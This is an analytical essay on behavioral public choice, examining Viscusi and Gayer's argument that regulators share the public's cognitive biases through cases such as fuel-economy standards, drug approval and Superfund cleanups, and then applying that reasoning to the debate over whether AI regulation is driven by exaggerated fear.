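# Behavioral public choice and cognitive bias in AI risk regulation

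## What did Viscusi and Gayer argue?

Behavioral public choice studies how cognitive biases and political incentives together shape the decisions of voters, legislators and regulators. It grew out of behavioral economics and public choice. Behavioral economics documents how people's choices depart from the rational choices of economic theory. Public choice, the economic study of politics, assumes that officials and voters respond to incentives as people in markets do.

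In *Behavioral Public Choice* (2015), the American economists W. Kip Viscusi of Vanderbilt University and Ted Gayer of the Brookings Institution criticized regulators' growing habit of justifying rules on the ground that people make mistakes and need protection from them. They argued that the officials who write such rules, and the voters who press for them, are prone to the same mistakes, so policy often builds in the biases instead of correcting them. Their examples mostly concern cars, drugs, food and hazardous waste, and they do not discuss AI. Writers on AI regulation have since used similar reasoning to reach opposite conclusions, some arguing that exaggerated fear drives the rules and others that governments neglect grave risks.

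### Why governments regulate

In the textbook account, voluntary trade leaves both sides better off, and government has a reason to step in only when the market fails. Markets can fail when a monopolist restricts output to keep prices high, or when a seller knows something the buyer does not. They can also fail because of externalities, which are harms or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. Pollution is the standard example. A factory and its customer both gain from a sale, but the neighbors breathe the smoke. Economists have long favored taxing the smoke so that the factory's prices reflect the harm.

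Under that account, the government has no grounds to protect a customer from her own choices. Economists mostly resisted paternalism, the practice of restricting or steering people's choices for their own good, because they assumed that an informed buyer knows what she wants better than an official does. Behavioral economists weakened that assumption by finding that people procrastinate, weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, and respond more to a sales tax when the price tag includes it than when the cashier adds it at the register.

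People also tend to overestimate small risks of death, such as botulism and lightning, and to underestimate large ones, such as stroke and heart disease. One cause is the availability heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In a later article, *Rational Benefit Assessment for an Irrational World*, Viscusi and Gayer (2016) give the example of the public's mistaken belief that a visitor to Israel is more likely to die in a terrorist attack than in a car accident. Sunstein (2013) points out in *The Storrs Lectures* that the heuristic can also lead people to neglect a real problem because no recent misfortune comes to mind.

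Viscusi and Gayer use the term "behavioral failure" for cases where such biases lead people to harm themselves, and they follow the behavioral literature in counting these as a kind of market failure. The mildest remedy is a nudge, such as a label, warning or default setting, which steers people while leaving every option open. From 2009 to 2012, the White House office that reviews federal regulations was run by Cass Sunstein, a law professor who wrote the book *Nudge* with the economist Richard Thaler. Remedies have always gone beyond nudges, though. In *Behavioral Science in the Administrative State*, Sunstein (2023) describes mandates, bans and taxes based on behavioral findings, and reports that draft federal guidance from that year listed "behavioral biases" alongside externalities as a basis for regulation.

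### From biased people to biased policy

Viscusi and Gayer start from the fact that regulators have the same minds as everyone else, and complain that behavioral economists tend to forget this once they turn to remedies. They cite a count of 67 behavioral articles that proposed paternalistic policies, drawn from ten journals over ten years. Of these, 64 (95.5%) contained no analysis of the policymakers' own cognitive abilities. An article can omit this analysis and still be right about consumers. The sample was also small, and it measures what economists left out, not how biased officials are.

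Even if officials are immune to these biases, they work in a democracy, where voters' biases can affect policy. If voters choose by majority among stricter and looser versions of a food-safety rule, and each prefers the version closest to his or her own favorite, the middle voter's favorite beats any alternative. At least half the voters prefer it to anything stricter, and at least half prefer it to anything looser. Economists call this the median-voter result. Random errors, with some people too fearful and others too relaxed, would leave the middle roughly where it should be, but a bias that most voters share shifts both the middle and the resulting policy.

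Voters also have little reason to correct their false beliefs. Lucas and Tasić (2015), in *Behavioral Public Choice and the Law*, note that a single vote almost never decides an election, so a voter who is wrong about policy faces practically no consequences for it, unlike a shopper who is wrong about a product. This seems right, but regulators do not stand for election, so the pressure from voters has to reach them through legislators and public outcry. Viscusi and Gayer say little about how much of it does.

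Viscusi and Gayer also argue that private people have more reason than officials to spend time and money finding out the truth, because a consumer who buys the wrong car has to live with it and the official whose rule led her to buy it does not. They cite experimental evidence that incentives can partly reduce bias through learning, at least for some kinds of decisions. That qualification matters for car purchases, because someone who buys a car once in many years has few chances to learn. In their 2016 article, they list the frequency of a decision and the chance to learn from past mistakes among the ways choices differ.

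Politics also adds pressures unrelated to psychology. A small group with a great deal at stake can outlobby a large group whose members each lose a little. Viscusi and Gayer adopt the public choice economist William Niskanen's view that regulators try to expand their authority. They predict that agencies will select the behavioral findings that support more control and ignore those that support less.

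These steps do not depend on one another. An unbiased official may still give in to biased voters, and an agency under no public pressure may still want a larger remit. This makes the argument hard to refute, but also hard to measure, since Viscusi and Gayer do not estimate how far each step shifts policy. They leave open whether people choosing for themselves in a market are more or less prone to error than the people who regulate them.

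### The fuel-economy standards

Their most detailed case is a set of American rules on the energy use of cars, trucks and appliances, which they had already criticized in *Overriding Consumer Preferences with Energy Regulations* (Gayer and Viscusi 2012). Before an agency issues a major rule, its analysts add up the benefits and costs in money. By the usual method, a rule that takes a car off the market imposes a cost on the people who would have bought it. The fuel savings from the car they must buy instead don't count as a benefit, because they could already have chosen that car and didn't. To count them, the agency has to claim that the buyers were making a mistake.

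The Department of Transportation estimated that the standards for cars and light trucks would cost $177 billion and produce $521 billion in benefits, $440 billion of which came from correcting supposed consumer error. Without that amount, the benefits would be $81 billion, less than half the cost. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated total benefits of $613 billion, with 87% coming from the same source. In the speech *Energy efficiency, risk and uncertainty, and behavioral public choice*, Gayer (2015) said that about 1% of the benefits for cars came from the effect of greenhouse gas cuts on the United States and another 6% from their effect on other countries. The public saw these as environmental rules, but by the agencies' own estimates they were mostly consumer protection.

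Defenders of the standards do not dispute the arithmetic. Sunstein agrees that current fuel-economy mandates would fail a cost-benefit test without the behavioral findings, and he acknowledges that people still debate whether consumers make these errors and how large they are. The cost-benefit case for the standards therefore depends on whether the $440 billion is real.

The evidence for it is the "energy-efficiency gap", the finding that people pay less for efficiency than the future savings seem to warrant. The gap's apparent size depends on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a person marks down money that arrives later. A feature that saves $100 a year for ten years is worth about $853 today at the 3% rate the agencies used, but about $671 at 8%. A buyer who refuses to pay $750 for it therefore seems to be making a mistake at 3% but not at 8%. Gayer and Viscusi cite a study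 of used-car prices, which Viscusi co-wrote, that found buyers discounting at 11% to 17%, a range that included the going rate on car loans at the time.

There are other explanations that don't involve consumer bias. A buyer may care about acceleration, or may expect to move house before an efficient air conditioner pays for itself. Engineers can also overestimate savings, as one study found for attic insulation. The agencies have an even harder time explaining the savings that heavy-truck buyers pass up. Most heavy trucks belong to businesses with narrow margins and large fuel bills, and the official analysis required those businesses to be forgoing savings year after year. The EPA itself called the unclaimed savings from fuel economy "a conundrum from an economic perspective".

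Viscusi and Gayer conclude that the evidence of consumer error is very weak. They are probably right that the agencies assumed far too much. But the rule's costs exceed its other benefits by $96 billion, so it would break even if about 22% of the $440 billion in claimed savings came from correcting real errors. Their claim that the true figure is much smaller than the official one does not settle whether it falls below that level. However, the official costs may be too low, because the agencies left out other features that buyers give up for efficiency. A Resources for the Future paper, *How Much Do Consumers Value Fuel Economy and Performance?*, supports Viscusi and Gayer on this point. It found that tighter standards had cut fuel costs but had roughly zero net effect on consumers' well-being, in a period when carmakers were giving up improvements in performance to meet the standards.

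In 2011 the EPA required every new car to carry a label that included its annual fuel cost and a comparison of its five-year fuel cost with that of an average new vehicle. The label was a nudge that addressed nearly all the mistakes the agency would soon blame for poor car choices, such as inattention to future costs, bad arithmetic and reliance on rules of thumb. Yet the EPA's analysts left the label out of their justification for the mandate. Gayer argued in his speech that the mandate had less error to correct if the label worked, and that the agency should never have issued the label if it didn't.

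The dilemma is somewhat too simple, because a label can work in part, and Viscusi and Gayer concede in their 2015 article that an agency may consistently want both rules. But because the agency ignored its own labels, it lacked the estimate it needed of how much consumer error would remain once the stickers were on the cars. Behavioral economists generally recommend softer tools such as labels, yet the agency cited behavioral economics to justify the harder rule. Viscusi and Gayer think this supports Niskanen, since an agency that wanted more authority would act this way. Elsewhere in the article, they also suggest that the agency may simply have doubted that stickers change what people buy.

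### Drug approval

In the fuel-economy case, officials assume that other people are biased, but Viscusi and Gayer think that the regulation of new medicines is itself biased. If a drug would cause five deaths and prevent ten, they would count a net five lives saved and approve it. People do not naturally count this way, because they weigh losses more heavily than gains. One review that Viscusi and Gayer cite found that people demand, on average, about seven times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it.

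The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, follows the old medical maxim "first, do no harm." If it approves a drug that kills people, the victims can be identified and the mistake is plainly the agency's. If it rejects or delays a drug that would have saved people, they die of their diseases, and usually nobody can tell which of the dead the drug would have saved. The public sees the first kind of error and hardly notices the second, so the agency has a strong incentive to be too cautious.

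AIDS patients were an exception. They knew who they were and what they stood to lose, they lobbied hard, and the FDA gave them faster access to new drugs. Here an organized interest pushed policy towards the better balance, which fits poorly with the worry that such groups distort it. The cause of the FDA's caution is also unclear. Officials may hold a drug back because they feel a visible death more keenly than an invisible one, which is a bias, or because they fear blame, which is a sensible response to incentives. The theory includes both, so Viscusi and Gayer do not need to separate them, but anyone hoping to fix the problem would, because training might reduce the bias but would do nothing about the blame. Viscusi and Gayer do not count the deaths on either side, so the size of the distortion remains unknown.

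### What they accept and what they ask for

Viscusi and Gayer accept that some behavioral justifications for government action are valid and won't necessarily be misused. They also accept the older justifications, and Gayer said in his speech that he would have the government put a price on pollution directly. The comparison with private choice is strongest as an argument against paternalism. It is weaker when a factory's smoke harms the neighbors, because leaving the decision to the factory and its customers doesn't protect them. But Viscusi and Gayer extend the charge of bias to risk policy in general, including the Superfund program for cleaning up hazardous waste and the enormous differences in what separate rules cost per life saved.

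Their recommendations are modest. Before overriding people's choices, an agency should measure how common and how large the supposed error is in that setting, and check whether it is an error or only a difference in taste. Officials should also ask which biases their own remedy is likely to contain. Viscusi and Gayer write that any critical review of private failures should come with "a comparable assessment of government failures". In the 2012 paper they put the burden of proof on the agency, so the agency loses when the evidence is thin on both sides, as it often is.

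In their 2016 article, Viscusi and Gayer turn the first of these demands into what they call a "behavioral transfer" test. Economists who apply a value estimated for one group of people to another have long had to show that the two cases are alike. Viscusi and Gayer want the same scrutiny, or stricter, for psychological findings. A classroom experiment with small prizes may show that a bias exists but not how large it is when a family buys a car.

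They apply the test to the value of a statistical life, the number agencies use to price small reductions in the risk of death. The gap between what people demand and what they will pay might suggest cutting that number by a factor of three to seven, which would make many safety rules harder to justify. But a study of workers who changed jobs, also co-written by Viscusi, found no statistically significant gap in the wages they traded for risk. Viscusi and Gayer therefore leave the number unchanged, so in this case their test supports keeping a figure that makes regulation easier to justify.

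Their benchmark can also justify more or less regulation. They ask what fully informed, fully rational people would choose, using the average estimate of a risk and giving no weight to dislike of uncertain odds. They would therefore clean up a dangerous waste site rather than a harmless one that frightens people more. By the same reasoning, they support policies that discourage the use of products whose health risks consumers underestimate.

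### The reply that officials think harder

The most natural objection is that regulators at work think differently from consumers. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished System 1, which is fast and automatic, from System 2, which is slow and deliberate, and most of the biases come from System 1. A shopper has a few minutes and other things on her mind, while an agency has months and employs economists and scientists to calculate consequences. Sunstein therefore expects System 2 thinking to have a good deal of influence in government, and thinks specialists can help overcome errors that would otherwise affect public decisions.

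Viscusi and Gayer grant that agencies have information and staff that the public lacks, but they cite critics who think that narrow expertise breeds overconfidence and that experts may understand less than the participants in a decentralized market do collectively. Neither side offers measurements here. Sunstein concedes that a recent disaster can sway officials as it sways anyone, and that the prospect of a disaster, and of being blamed for it, can do the same. In the same lectures he called for a field of behavioral public choice, which did not yet exist, and Viscusi and Gayer present their article as an answer to that call.

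## How strong is the evidence that regulators share the public's biases?

Evidence that the public overestimates rare causes of death and underestimates common ones goes back to a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues. Viscusi and Gayer argue that people who overestimate a small risk also overestimate the benefit of eliminating it, so they press for zero risk. They also argue that because people's estimates of large and small risks are too close together, people undervalue measures, such as seat belts, that reduce a large risk without eliminating it. *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks* provides further evidence that people overreact to new threats, which may create pressure for wasteful rules.

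Some errors in judging risk may come from ignorance rather than faulty reasoning. Someone with only a vague idea of how many people die of botulism or stroke will guess a middling number for both, overestimating deaths from botulism and underestimating deaths from stroke. If so, people who know more should make smaller errors. Viscusi found in a survey that judges made the same errors as the public, but smaller ones, perhaps because they had read about or handled so many accident cases. This partly weakens the thesis that officials share the public's biases, since regulators also work with particular risks for a living.

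Judges' experience did not remove all their biases. In hypothetical cases, Viscusi also asked judges attending a legal education program whether a company should sell a new drug with an uncertain risk or another drug with a higher but known risk. Most recommended the second. This goes beyond ordinary ambiguity aversion, the preference for a known probability over an uncertain one with the same average, because the judges accepted a higher average risk to avoid the uncertainty. But they were answering questions on a course, without the staff or time that an agency has.

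### Experiments on officials and politicians

Other researchers have tested policymakers directly. In *Biased Policy Professionals* (2019), Sheheryar Banuri, Stefan Dercon and Varun Gauri ran experiments on staff of the World Bank and of Britain's aid ministry. In one, they asked staff to interpret a table of figures, telling some that it came from a trial of a skin cream and others that it concerned minimum wages and poverty. The numbers were the same, but staff read them less accurately when the subject was minimum wages, and their errors tended to favor their political views. Staff were also prone to spending more on a failing project because of the money already spent. Another experiment suggested that discussion with colleagues could reduce some of these errors.

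Lior Sheffer and colleagues, in *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), gave similar tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and to ordinary citizens. The politicians were at least as prone to the standard errors of judgment. They were more reluctant to abandon a failing investment and more inclined to keep whichever policy the question presented as the status quo.

These experiments are the best evidence that holding office does not remove bias. They do not show that officials exaggerate small risks, which is the bias that matters most to Viscusi and Gayer. They also do not show how much of an individual's error remains in a rule after economists, lawyers and outside commenters have worked on it. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's commentary *Behavioural Government* (2018) describes the research on regulators' biases as growing but still limited.

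### What the Superfund data show

Viscusi and Gayer rely heavily on evidence from the Superfund program for hazardous waste, which Congress created in 1980. Viscusi and the economist James Hamilton had collected the EPA's documents for 150 sites where the agency chose a remedy in 1991 or 1992.

To estimate the cancer risk from a solvent in the groundwater, an EPA analyst multiplied its concentration by the amount of water a resident would drink over the years, and then by the chemical's potency. Viscusi and Hamilton (1997), in *The Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Reforms for Superfund*, show that each number came from the high end of its range. The analyst assumed that the resident drank two liters a day (about the 90th percentile) for 30 years (about the 95th). Using these figures instead of the averages, 1.4 liters and nine years, made the estimate almost five times as large. The potency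 figure was an upper bound and might include a safety factor of 10 or 100. The resulting risk estimate was conservative, meaning deliberately set towards the high end of the plausible range.

Viscusi and Gayer illustrate how such choices compound with an example of four inputs, each set at its 95th percentile. They raise 0.05 to the fourth power and conclude that the true risk has only a 6.25 in a million chance of being as high as the estimate. This is wrong because 6.25 in a million is the chance that four independent inputs all exceed their 95th percentiles. The true risk can exceed the estimate without that happening, for instance if one input is far above its 95th percentile and the others are slightly below theirs.

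The correct figure depends on how the inputs vary. If the four inputs are independent and lognormal (their logarithms follow a bell curve) and have the same spread, σ, then on the logarithmic scale each 95th percentile lies 1.645σ above the median. The estimate therefore lies 4 × 1.645σ, or 6.58σ, above the median of the product. The product's spread is only 2σ, because independent variations partly cancel and the spread grows with the square root of the number of inputs. This puts the estimate 6.58 / 2 = 3.29 standard deviations above the median, so the true risk exceeds it about 1 time in 2,000, which is 80 times as often as Viscusi and Gayer calculated.

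Equal spread is also the most extreme case for independent lognormal inputs. If one input varies far more than the rest, the chance moves back towards 1 in 20. The example also exaggerates what the EPA did. Viscusi and Gayer mention the highest concentration found at a site as a typical input, but according to the 1997 article, analysts used the lower of that figure and a high-end estimate of the site's average.

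The argument is still right in direction. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) had already shown that multiplying high percentiles gives a result at an even higher percentile, sometimes a much higher one. The Superfund data also support the argument without the faulty sum. In over two-thirds of the soil and groundwater pathways by which chemicals could reach people, the EPA's estimate was beyond the 99th percentile of the actual risk distribution, even without counting the cautious potency figures. *Conservative versus Mean Risk Assessments* (Viscusi, Hamilton and Dockins, 1997) found that conservative inputs at 141 sites gave risk estimates 27 times as high as average inputs did. With average inputs, cleanup would have been optional at over 40% of the sites that required it.

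The agency also calculated the risk to one person who might be exposed, without asking how many such people there were. In one New Hampshire case, described by the future Supreme Court justice Stephen Breyer, the parties fought over a final $9.3 million of cleanup. The extra work would have raised the number of days a year on which children could safely eat small amounts of the site's dirt from 70 to 245, but the site was a swamp where no children played.

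Viscusi and Hamilton combined the EPA's risk figures with the number of people who would be exposed if land use did not change. They estimated that the 150 sites would cause 731 extra cancer cases over 30 years, 652 of them at a single site in Sunnyvale, California. Cleaning up the median site would prevent 0.017 cases. Only ten sites had one or more expected cases.

### What drove the cleanup decisions

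High estimates do not show why officials made them. In *Are Risk Regulators Rational?*, Viscusi and Hamilton (1999) compared 130 sites statistically to test whether cleanup targets reflected efficiency, political factors or biases in risk perception. They found that the level of risk officials aimed for depended largely on politics and perception. The pattern was consistent with the availability heuristic and with anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to an initial number. Officials also weighed risks to people who might move near a site the same as risks to people who already lived there. Political factors had the most influence on how much the EPA would pay to prevent a case of cancer at the least efficient cleanups.

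This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether regulators at work share the public's biases, and it supports the view that they do. But the evidence for bias is the pattern of their decisions, and fear of blame alone could have produced the same pattern, as it could have produced the FDA's caution over new drugs.

The EPA also took cost into account. Gupta, Van Houtven and Cropper studied its decisions at more than 100 Superfund sites and found that it preferred permanent solutions, such as burning contaminated soil, to containing the soil in place, but only up to a certain cost. At larger sites, it seemed willing to pay up to $40 million more to burn the soil. The researchers found little evidence that the income or other social characteristics of the surrounding community affected this tradeoff.

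The GW Regulatory Studies Center commentary links the EPA's high estimates to public alarm over Love Canal, a neighborhood in New York State built on a chemical dump. But alarm does not always produce stricter laws. *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?* examined votes in Congress soon after five environmental shocks, including Love Canal, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. On average, representatives became less likely to vote for the related bills. Congress still held the votes, so the disasters may have affected the agenda more than the members.

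### Caution or error?

An official can overstate a risk because the law requires it. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set air quality standards with an adequate margin of safety and without regard to cost. The Supreme Court has refused to make the workplace safety agency balance costs against benefits, because the agency's statute requires it to protect workers wherever feasible. Officials can follow such laws without misjudging any probability. Viscusi and Gayer acknowledge that agencies are "not entirely to blame" for safety margins, which they think reflect the public's wish for zero risk. They may be right, but the bias would then be that of voters and legislators.

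Congress and the EPA share responsibility in the case of Superfund. Political pressure can also make regulation too weak, and critics accused the program's early officials of being too generous to polluters. Congress responded in 1986 by telling the agency to favor permanent remedies, so the preference that Gupta and colleagues found partly reflected that instruction. The EPA itself chose the high-end exposure figures. An Independent Institute review of Hamilton and Viscusi's book states that the law required the agency to consider the risk to an individual, but Hamilton and Viscusi point out that it did not, and that Congress had set only very vague goals.

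Even the agency's own choices may have been deliberate. The EPA's guidance manual called its assumptions the "reasonable maximum exposure", and officials presumably thought about the policy before putting it in a manual. If underestimating a cancer risk is worse than overestimating it, a high estimate is one way to allow for the difference. However, the inputs came from different percentiles, and the EPA did not state how cautious the final number was. If it didn't know the size of its safety margin, it can hardly have chosen it. *Perils of Prudence* makes a related complaint, that supposedly technical assumptions in cancer regulation often contain unacknowledged value judgments, which makes it harder to hold anyone accountable for them.

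The decision not to count people is easier to defend. The Independent Institute review describes two sites that would each cost $200 million to clean up. At one, 1,000 people each face a 1 in 1,000 chance of cancer, and at the other, 40,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 chance. The first cleanup would prevent one case and the second would prevent four, so Viscusi and Gayer would start with the second. The EPA's method favors the first, where each resident faces ten times the risk.

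In *The Superfund Debate* (2000), a review in Issues in Science and Technology, Katherine Probst argues that this is a choice between values that no calculation can settle. Pollution often moves slowly through the ground and reaches only a few people, so a government that counts only total cases will leave it in place unless its victims are "lucky enough to be many in number". She also defends some attention to future residents, since Love Canal became a disaster after people built houses on an old industrial site.

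Dan Kahan and colleagues made a broader objection of this kind in *Fear of Democracy* (2006), a critique of Sunstein's work on risk. They argued that people judge dangers partly through their cultural outlook, such as how much they value equality or individual freedom. Some of what Sunstein calls bias would then express values, which a democracy has reason to respect. This can explain why someone would spend more to protect a few people in great danger, but overestimating how many people die of botulism is still a factual error.

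Viscusi and Gayer do not count a consumer's difference in taste as an error, and by that standard the EPA's concern for the most exposed individual is not evidence of bias. The EPA's practice of counting imaginary future residents the same as real ones is much harder to explain as a matter of taste, because a future resident should count in proportion to the chance that they will exist. But according to Probst, the EPA has based its remedies on the likely future use of the land since 1995, which has led to cheaper cleanups. Viscusi and Gayer, writing 20 years later, still describe the old practice in the present tense.

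### Cost per life saved

Viscusi and Gayer also cite, as broad evidence, how much rules differ in cost per life saved. Transportation rules tend to cost about $3 million or less per life, while an EPA rule on wood-preserving chemicals costs $5.7 trillion per life. The EPA rule's actual cost is far lower than that, but the rule would save only a tiny fraction of one life. Viscusi and Gayer infer that the government could save more people for the same money by shifting effort from the expensive rules to the cheaper ones.

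The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling attacked tables of such figures in *Regulatory Costs of Mythic Proportions* (1998). The best known was by John Morrall, an economist at the White House budget office, and later official lists built on his figures. Heinzerling showed that his table included rules that had never taken effect, and that he had replaced some of the agencies' risk estimates with lower ones. He had also discounted future lives at 10% a year. At that rate, a life saved 30 years from now counts for about one-seventeenth of a life saved today, so a rule that prevents slow cancers looks about 17 times as expensive as it would without discounting.

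Her criticism seriously weakens the individual numbers, but it probably does not eliminate the spread between rules, since $5.7 trillion divided by 17 is still more than $300 billion. Some discounting is also standard practice when benefits come later than costs.

The Superfund figures, which are not from Morrall's table, are also sensitive to assumptions. Viscusi and Gayer give a median of $6.4 billion per cancer case prevented, citing Hamilton and Viscusi's 1999 book. In their 1997 article, Viscusi and Hamilton put the median at $384 million, about 6% of that. Much of the gap probably arises because the earlier figure still used fairly conservative exposure assumptions, and lower estimates of risk would raise the cost per case. Both figures are far above the roughly $5 million that Viscusi and Hamilton took from studies of what workers demand for accepting extra risk.

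All these cost figures for Superfund compare the full cost of cleanup with cancer cases alone. Probst objects that some of the most expensive sites are old mines, where the main worry is often damage to the nervous system from lead, so the method counts little of the benefit of cleaning them up. Hamilton and Viscusi knew about the problem and urged the EPA to study other illnesses, but the data did not exist.

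The spread is good evidence of waste but weak evidence that the officials in any one agency misjudge risk. Driesen (2001), in *Getting Our Priorities Straight*, asks what critics such as Sunstein and Breyer mean when they claim that the regulatory system has the wrong priorities. Nobody sets a single list of priorities for the whole government. Congress gives each agency its own task under its own statute, and Viscusi and Gayer themselves trace much of the inconsistency to those separate mandates.

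### How politics and bias combine

Bias and political pressure are hard to separate even in theory. James Cooper and William Kovacic, who worked on their article partly while at the Federal Trade Commission, built a simple model of a regulator who answers to politicians. In Cooper and Kovacic (2012), in *Behavioral economics*, she cares about choosing the policy that is best in the long run, but also about the budgets, promotions and good press that politicians can give her. The politicians want whatever wins votes soon. She ends up with a weighted average:

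policy = [θ × best + (1 − θ) × φ × expedient] / [θ + (1 − θ) × φ]

Here θ is the weight she puts on the long-run good, and φ measures how strongly the politicians can reward or punish her. Suppose the best policy is at 2 on some scale, the politicians want 10, θ is 0.5 and φ is 1. She chooses 6. If the availability heuristic leads her to believe that the best policy is at 4, she chooses 7. But an unbiased regulator would also choose 7 if her θ were only 0.375. Cooper and Kovacic acknowledge that someone who sees only the policy cannot tell whether the regulator is biased or puts less weight on the long-run good.

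Cooper and Kovacic also assume their model's most important result, that biases push regulators towards the expedient policy. They admit that this "risks converting our model into a tautology", but defend it as more realistic than the opposite assumption. Other biases could push either way. An attachment to the status quo, for example, protects both good and bad rules. Cooper and Kovacic conclude that nobody can predict which way a regulator with the full set of biases will err.

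Cooper and Kovacic are more persuasive about feedback. A firm that misjudges its customers soon sees its profits fall, but years may pass before anyone measures a rule's effects, and the official responsible may have left by then. The order in which information arrives can matter too. A competition regulator often first hears of a case from a staff memo that asks for an investigation, and the company gives its side much later. If she interprets all later evidence in light of that memo, she will intervene too often. Cooper and Kovacic suggest assigning a second team to argue against the case from the start, and rewarding agencies for results rather than the number of actions they take.

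Susan Dudley and Zhoudan Xie of George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center likewise argue that institutions can strengthen or weaken a bias. Expertise and better data should protect regulators from the availability heuristic, but wanting public and political support may stop them from using what they know. Agencies usually also have to analyze a rule's economic effects and invite public comment before issuing it, which makes it harder to act on sudden alarm. Dudley and Xie suggest that agencies disclose the studies they chose not to rely on, hear from a wider range of people before settling on a plan, and let outsiders review old rules. They present these ideas as preliminary and call for research on whether they would reduce regulators' errors.

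## Is AI regulation driven by exaggerated fear?

Viscusi and Gayer argued mainly against paternalism, and some proposals for AI are paternalistic. If a state limited how long lonely adults could talk to a companion chatbot, it would be protecting them from their own choices. Viscusi and Gayer's objection to the fuel-economy standards would apply directly, and the state would first have to show that users were making a mistake.

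Much AI legislation aims to protect people from AI systems they did not choose to use. In *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), Curl and Rozenshtein sort the harms that lawmakers try to prevent into six groups: misinformation, bias in automated decisions, loss of privacy, economic harm from automation, security threats and psychological harm. Only psychological harm falls mainly on people who chose to use the product, and some of those users are children. A job applicant rejected by a biased screening program did not choose the program, and a hospital attacked by criminals using an AI model may not use AI at all.

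When the harm falls on outsiders, as with a factory's smoke, private choosers are much less likely to have better incentives than officials. Lawsuits can make an AI developer pay for some of the damage, but not for more than the company is worth.

The claim that officials misjudge risk still applies, since officials who write AI rules are no less prone to bias than those who write rules for waste sites. But it also applies to developers. Someone who has released many models without a disaster may find one hard to imagine, and also has a financial interest in believing that the next model is safe. By Viscusi and Gayer's standard of comparing private and government failures, critics of AI regulators should assess developers too.

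### How fear spreads

An availability cascade is a self-reinforcing process in which repeated public expression of a belief makes it seem more plausible. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe two motives that drive it. People who know little about a danger learn from what others seem to believe, and people who have doubts keep quiet or pretend to agree because they don't want to look callous. Everyone else then hears mostly alarm, so alarming examples come to mind more easily. Activists, companies and officials, whom Kuran and Sunstein call "availability entrepreneurs" when they do this, can deliberately start a cascade by publicizing selected cases.

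Their main example is Love Canal. By 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company had dumped more than 21,000 tons of waste in the old canal. It then sold the land to the local school board for $1. The canal overflowed in 1976 after years of heavy rain and snow, and the local press began reporting residents' fears. Tests found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements, though the EPA reported that these levels were not threatening. Lois Gibbs, a local housewife, went door to door, organized protests and appeared on national television. In August 1978 the state health commissioner declared an emergency. The governor, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to relocate 239 families.

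By 1979, anyone who questioned the most alarming studies of Love Canal risked fierce public criticism. In May 1980, the *New York Times* ran a front-page story on a study that had found abnormal chromosomes in 11 of 36 residents. President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families that month, and Congress passed the Superfund law the same year. Scientists later discredited the study. Kuran and Sunstein wrote in 1999 that nobody had proved that the contamination, "assuming it occurred", ever posed a significant risk to anyone.

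Later research on Love Canal only partly supports the skeptics. New York's health department traced 6,181 former residents through 1996. *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2008) found 4% more deaths than expected from rates in the rest of the state outside New York City, a difference that chance could easily explain. *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2009) found 5% fewer cancers than expected, also within the range of chance. Reason's *Love Canal, Three Decades Later* treated the state's findings as vindicating the skeptics. But *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents, Niagara Falls, New York* (2011) reported a higher risk of premature birth among children born there before the evacuation.

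The contamination was also real. Officials took more than 800 air samples from 400 houses and found the highest levels of two industrial chemicals in the homes nearest the dump. The evacuation cut the residents' exposure short, so we can't tell from their later health what would have happened if they had stayed. Kuran and Sunstein were probably right that the public greatly overestimated the danger, but they were too quick to doubt that there was any danger.

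A cascade can spread a true belief as well as a false one. Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge that the campaigns behind cascades often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems, and their examples of cascades include the struggle for black civil rights. Even if a fear of AI spread through a cascade, it would not follow that the fear was exaggerated.

### The charge of an AI panic

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, critics of AI regulation began making an argument much like Viscusi and Gayer's. But they draw mainly on the history of technology and on other work in psychology and economics.

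Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Grady and Castro (2023) describe a four-stage "tech panic cycle" in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*. At first, few people know about a new technology and fear is low. Then activists raise the alarm, journalists and politicians repeat it, and fear peaks. Fear subsides as the public gets used to the technology, and finally those who raised the alarm move on to something else. Grady and Castro place generative AI in the stage of rising panic and urge lawmakers to pause any new rules aimed at it until the panic passes.

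Grady and Castro draw their evidence from printed books, recorded sound and film. Nineteenth-century newspapers blamed novels for suicides, and in 1927 a physician blamed the jazz age for tooth decay. These cases show that people can badly overestimate the dangers of new media, but Grady and Castro chose them knowing how they had turned out. A list that included cigarettes would also show underreaction. Kuran and Sunstein point out that smoking was killing about 400,000 Americans a year, yet it got far less government action than waste dumps did. Grady and Castro also say that policymakers were unlikely to do much to restrict the earlier technologies, so their history is better evidence of exaggerated fear than of bad laws. Since their cycle doesn't specify when fear should fade, persistent worry about AI could never refute it.

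The Abundance Institute, a group that favors light regulation, published a similar argument a year later. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, define a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to a new technology. They quote extreme statements at length, including a *Time* cover that read "THE END OF HUMANITY" and Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that governments be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. They accept that algorithms can pose real threats and that many critics are levelheaded, but worry that frightening language could push policymakers into rules that block useful inventions. The quotations show that such language reached major newspapers and magazines in 2023, but not how much of the coverage used it or whether it changed any legislator's mind.

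The economist James Broughel's case against hasty AI rules dates from the same early debate. *Rules for Robots*, published by the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, borrows the phrase "Ready! Fire! Aim!" from a former head of the EPA to describe regulating before anyone has shown that a problem exists. It would require regulators to present evidence of a substantial and typically systemic problem, define a goal, and list and rank the alternatives. This is close to what Viscusi and Gayer ask of agencies. Although the paper criticizes "AI doomsday" prophecies, it recommends evaluating existential risks (human extinction or a comparable disaster) carefully and giving them priority if they prove large enough. It proposes a standard of proof but provides little evidence about how likely the feared outcomes are.

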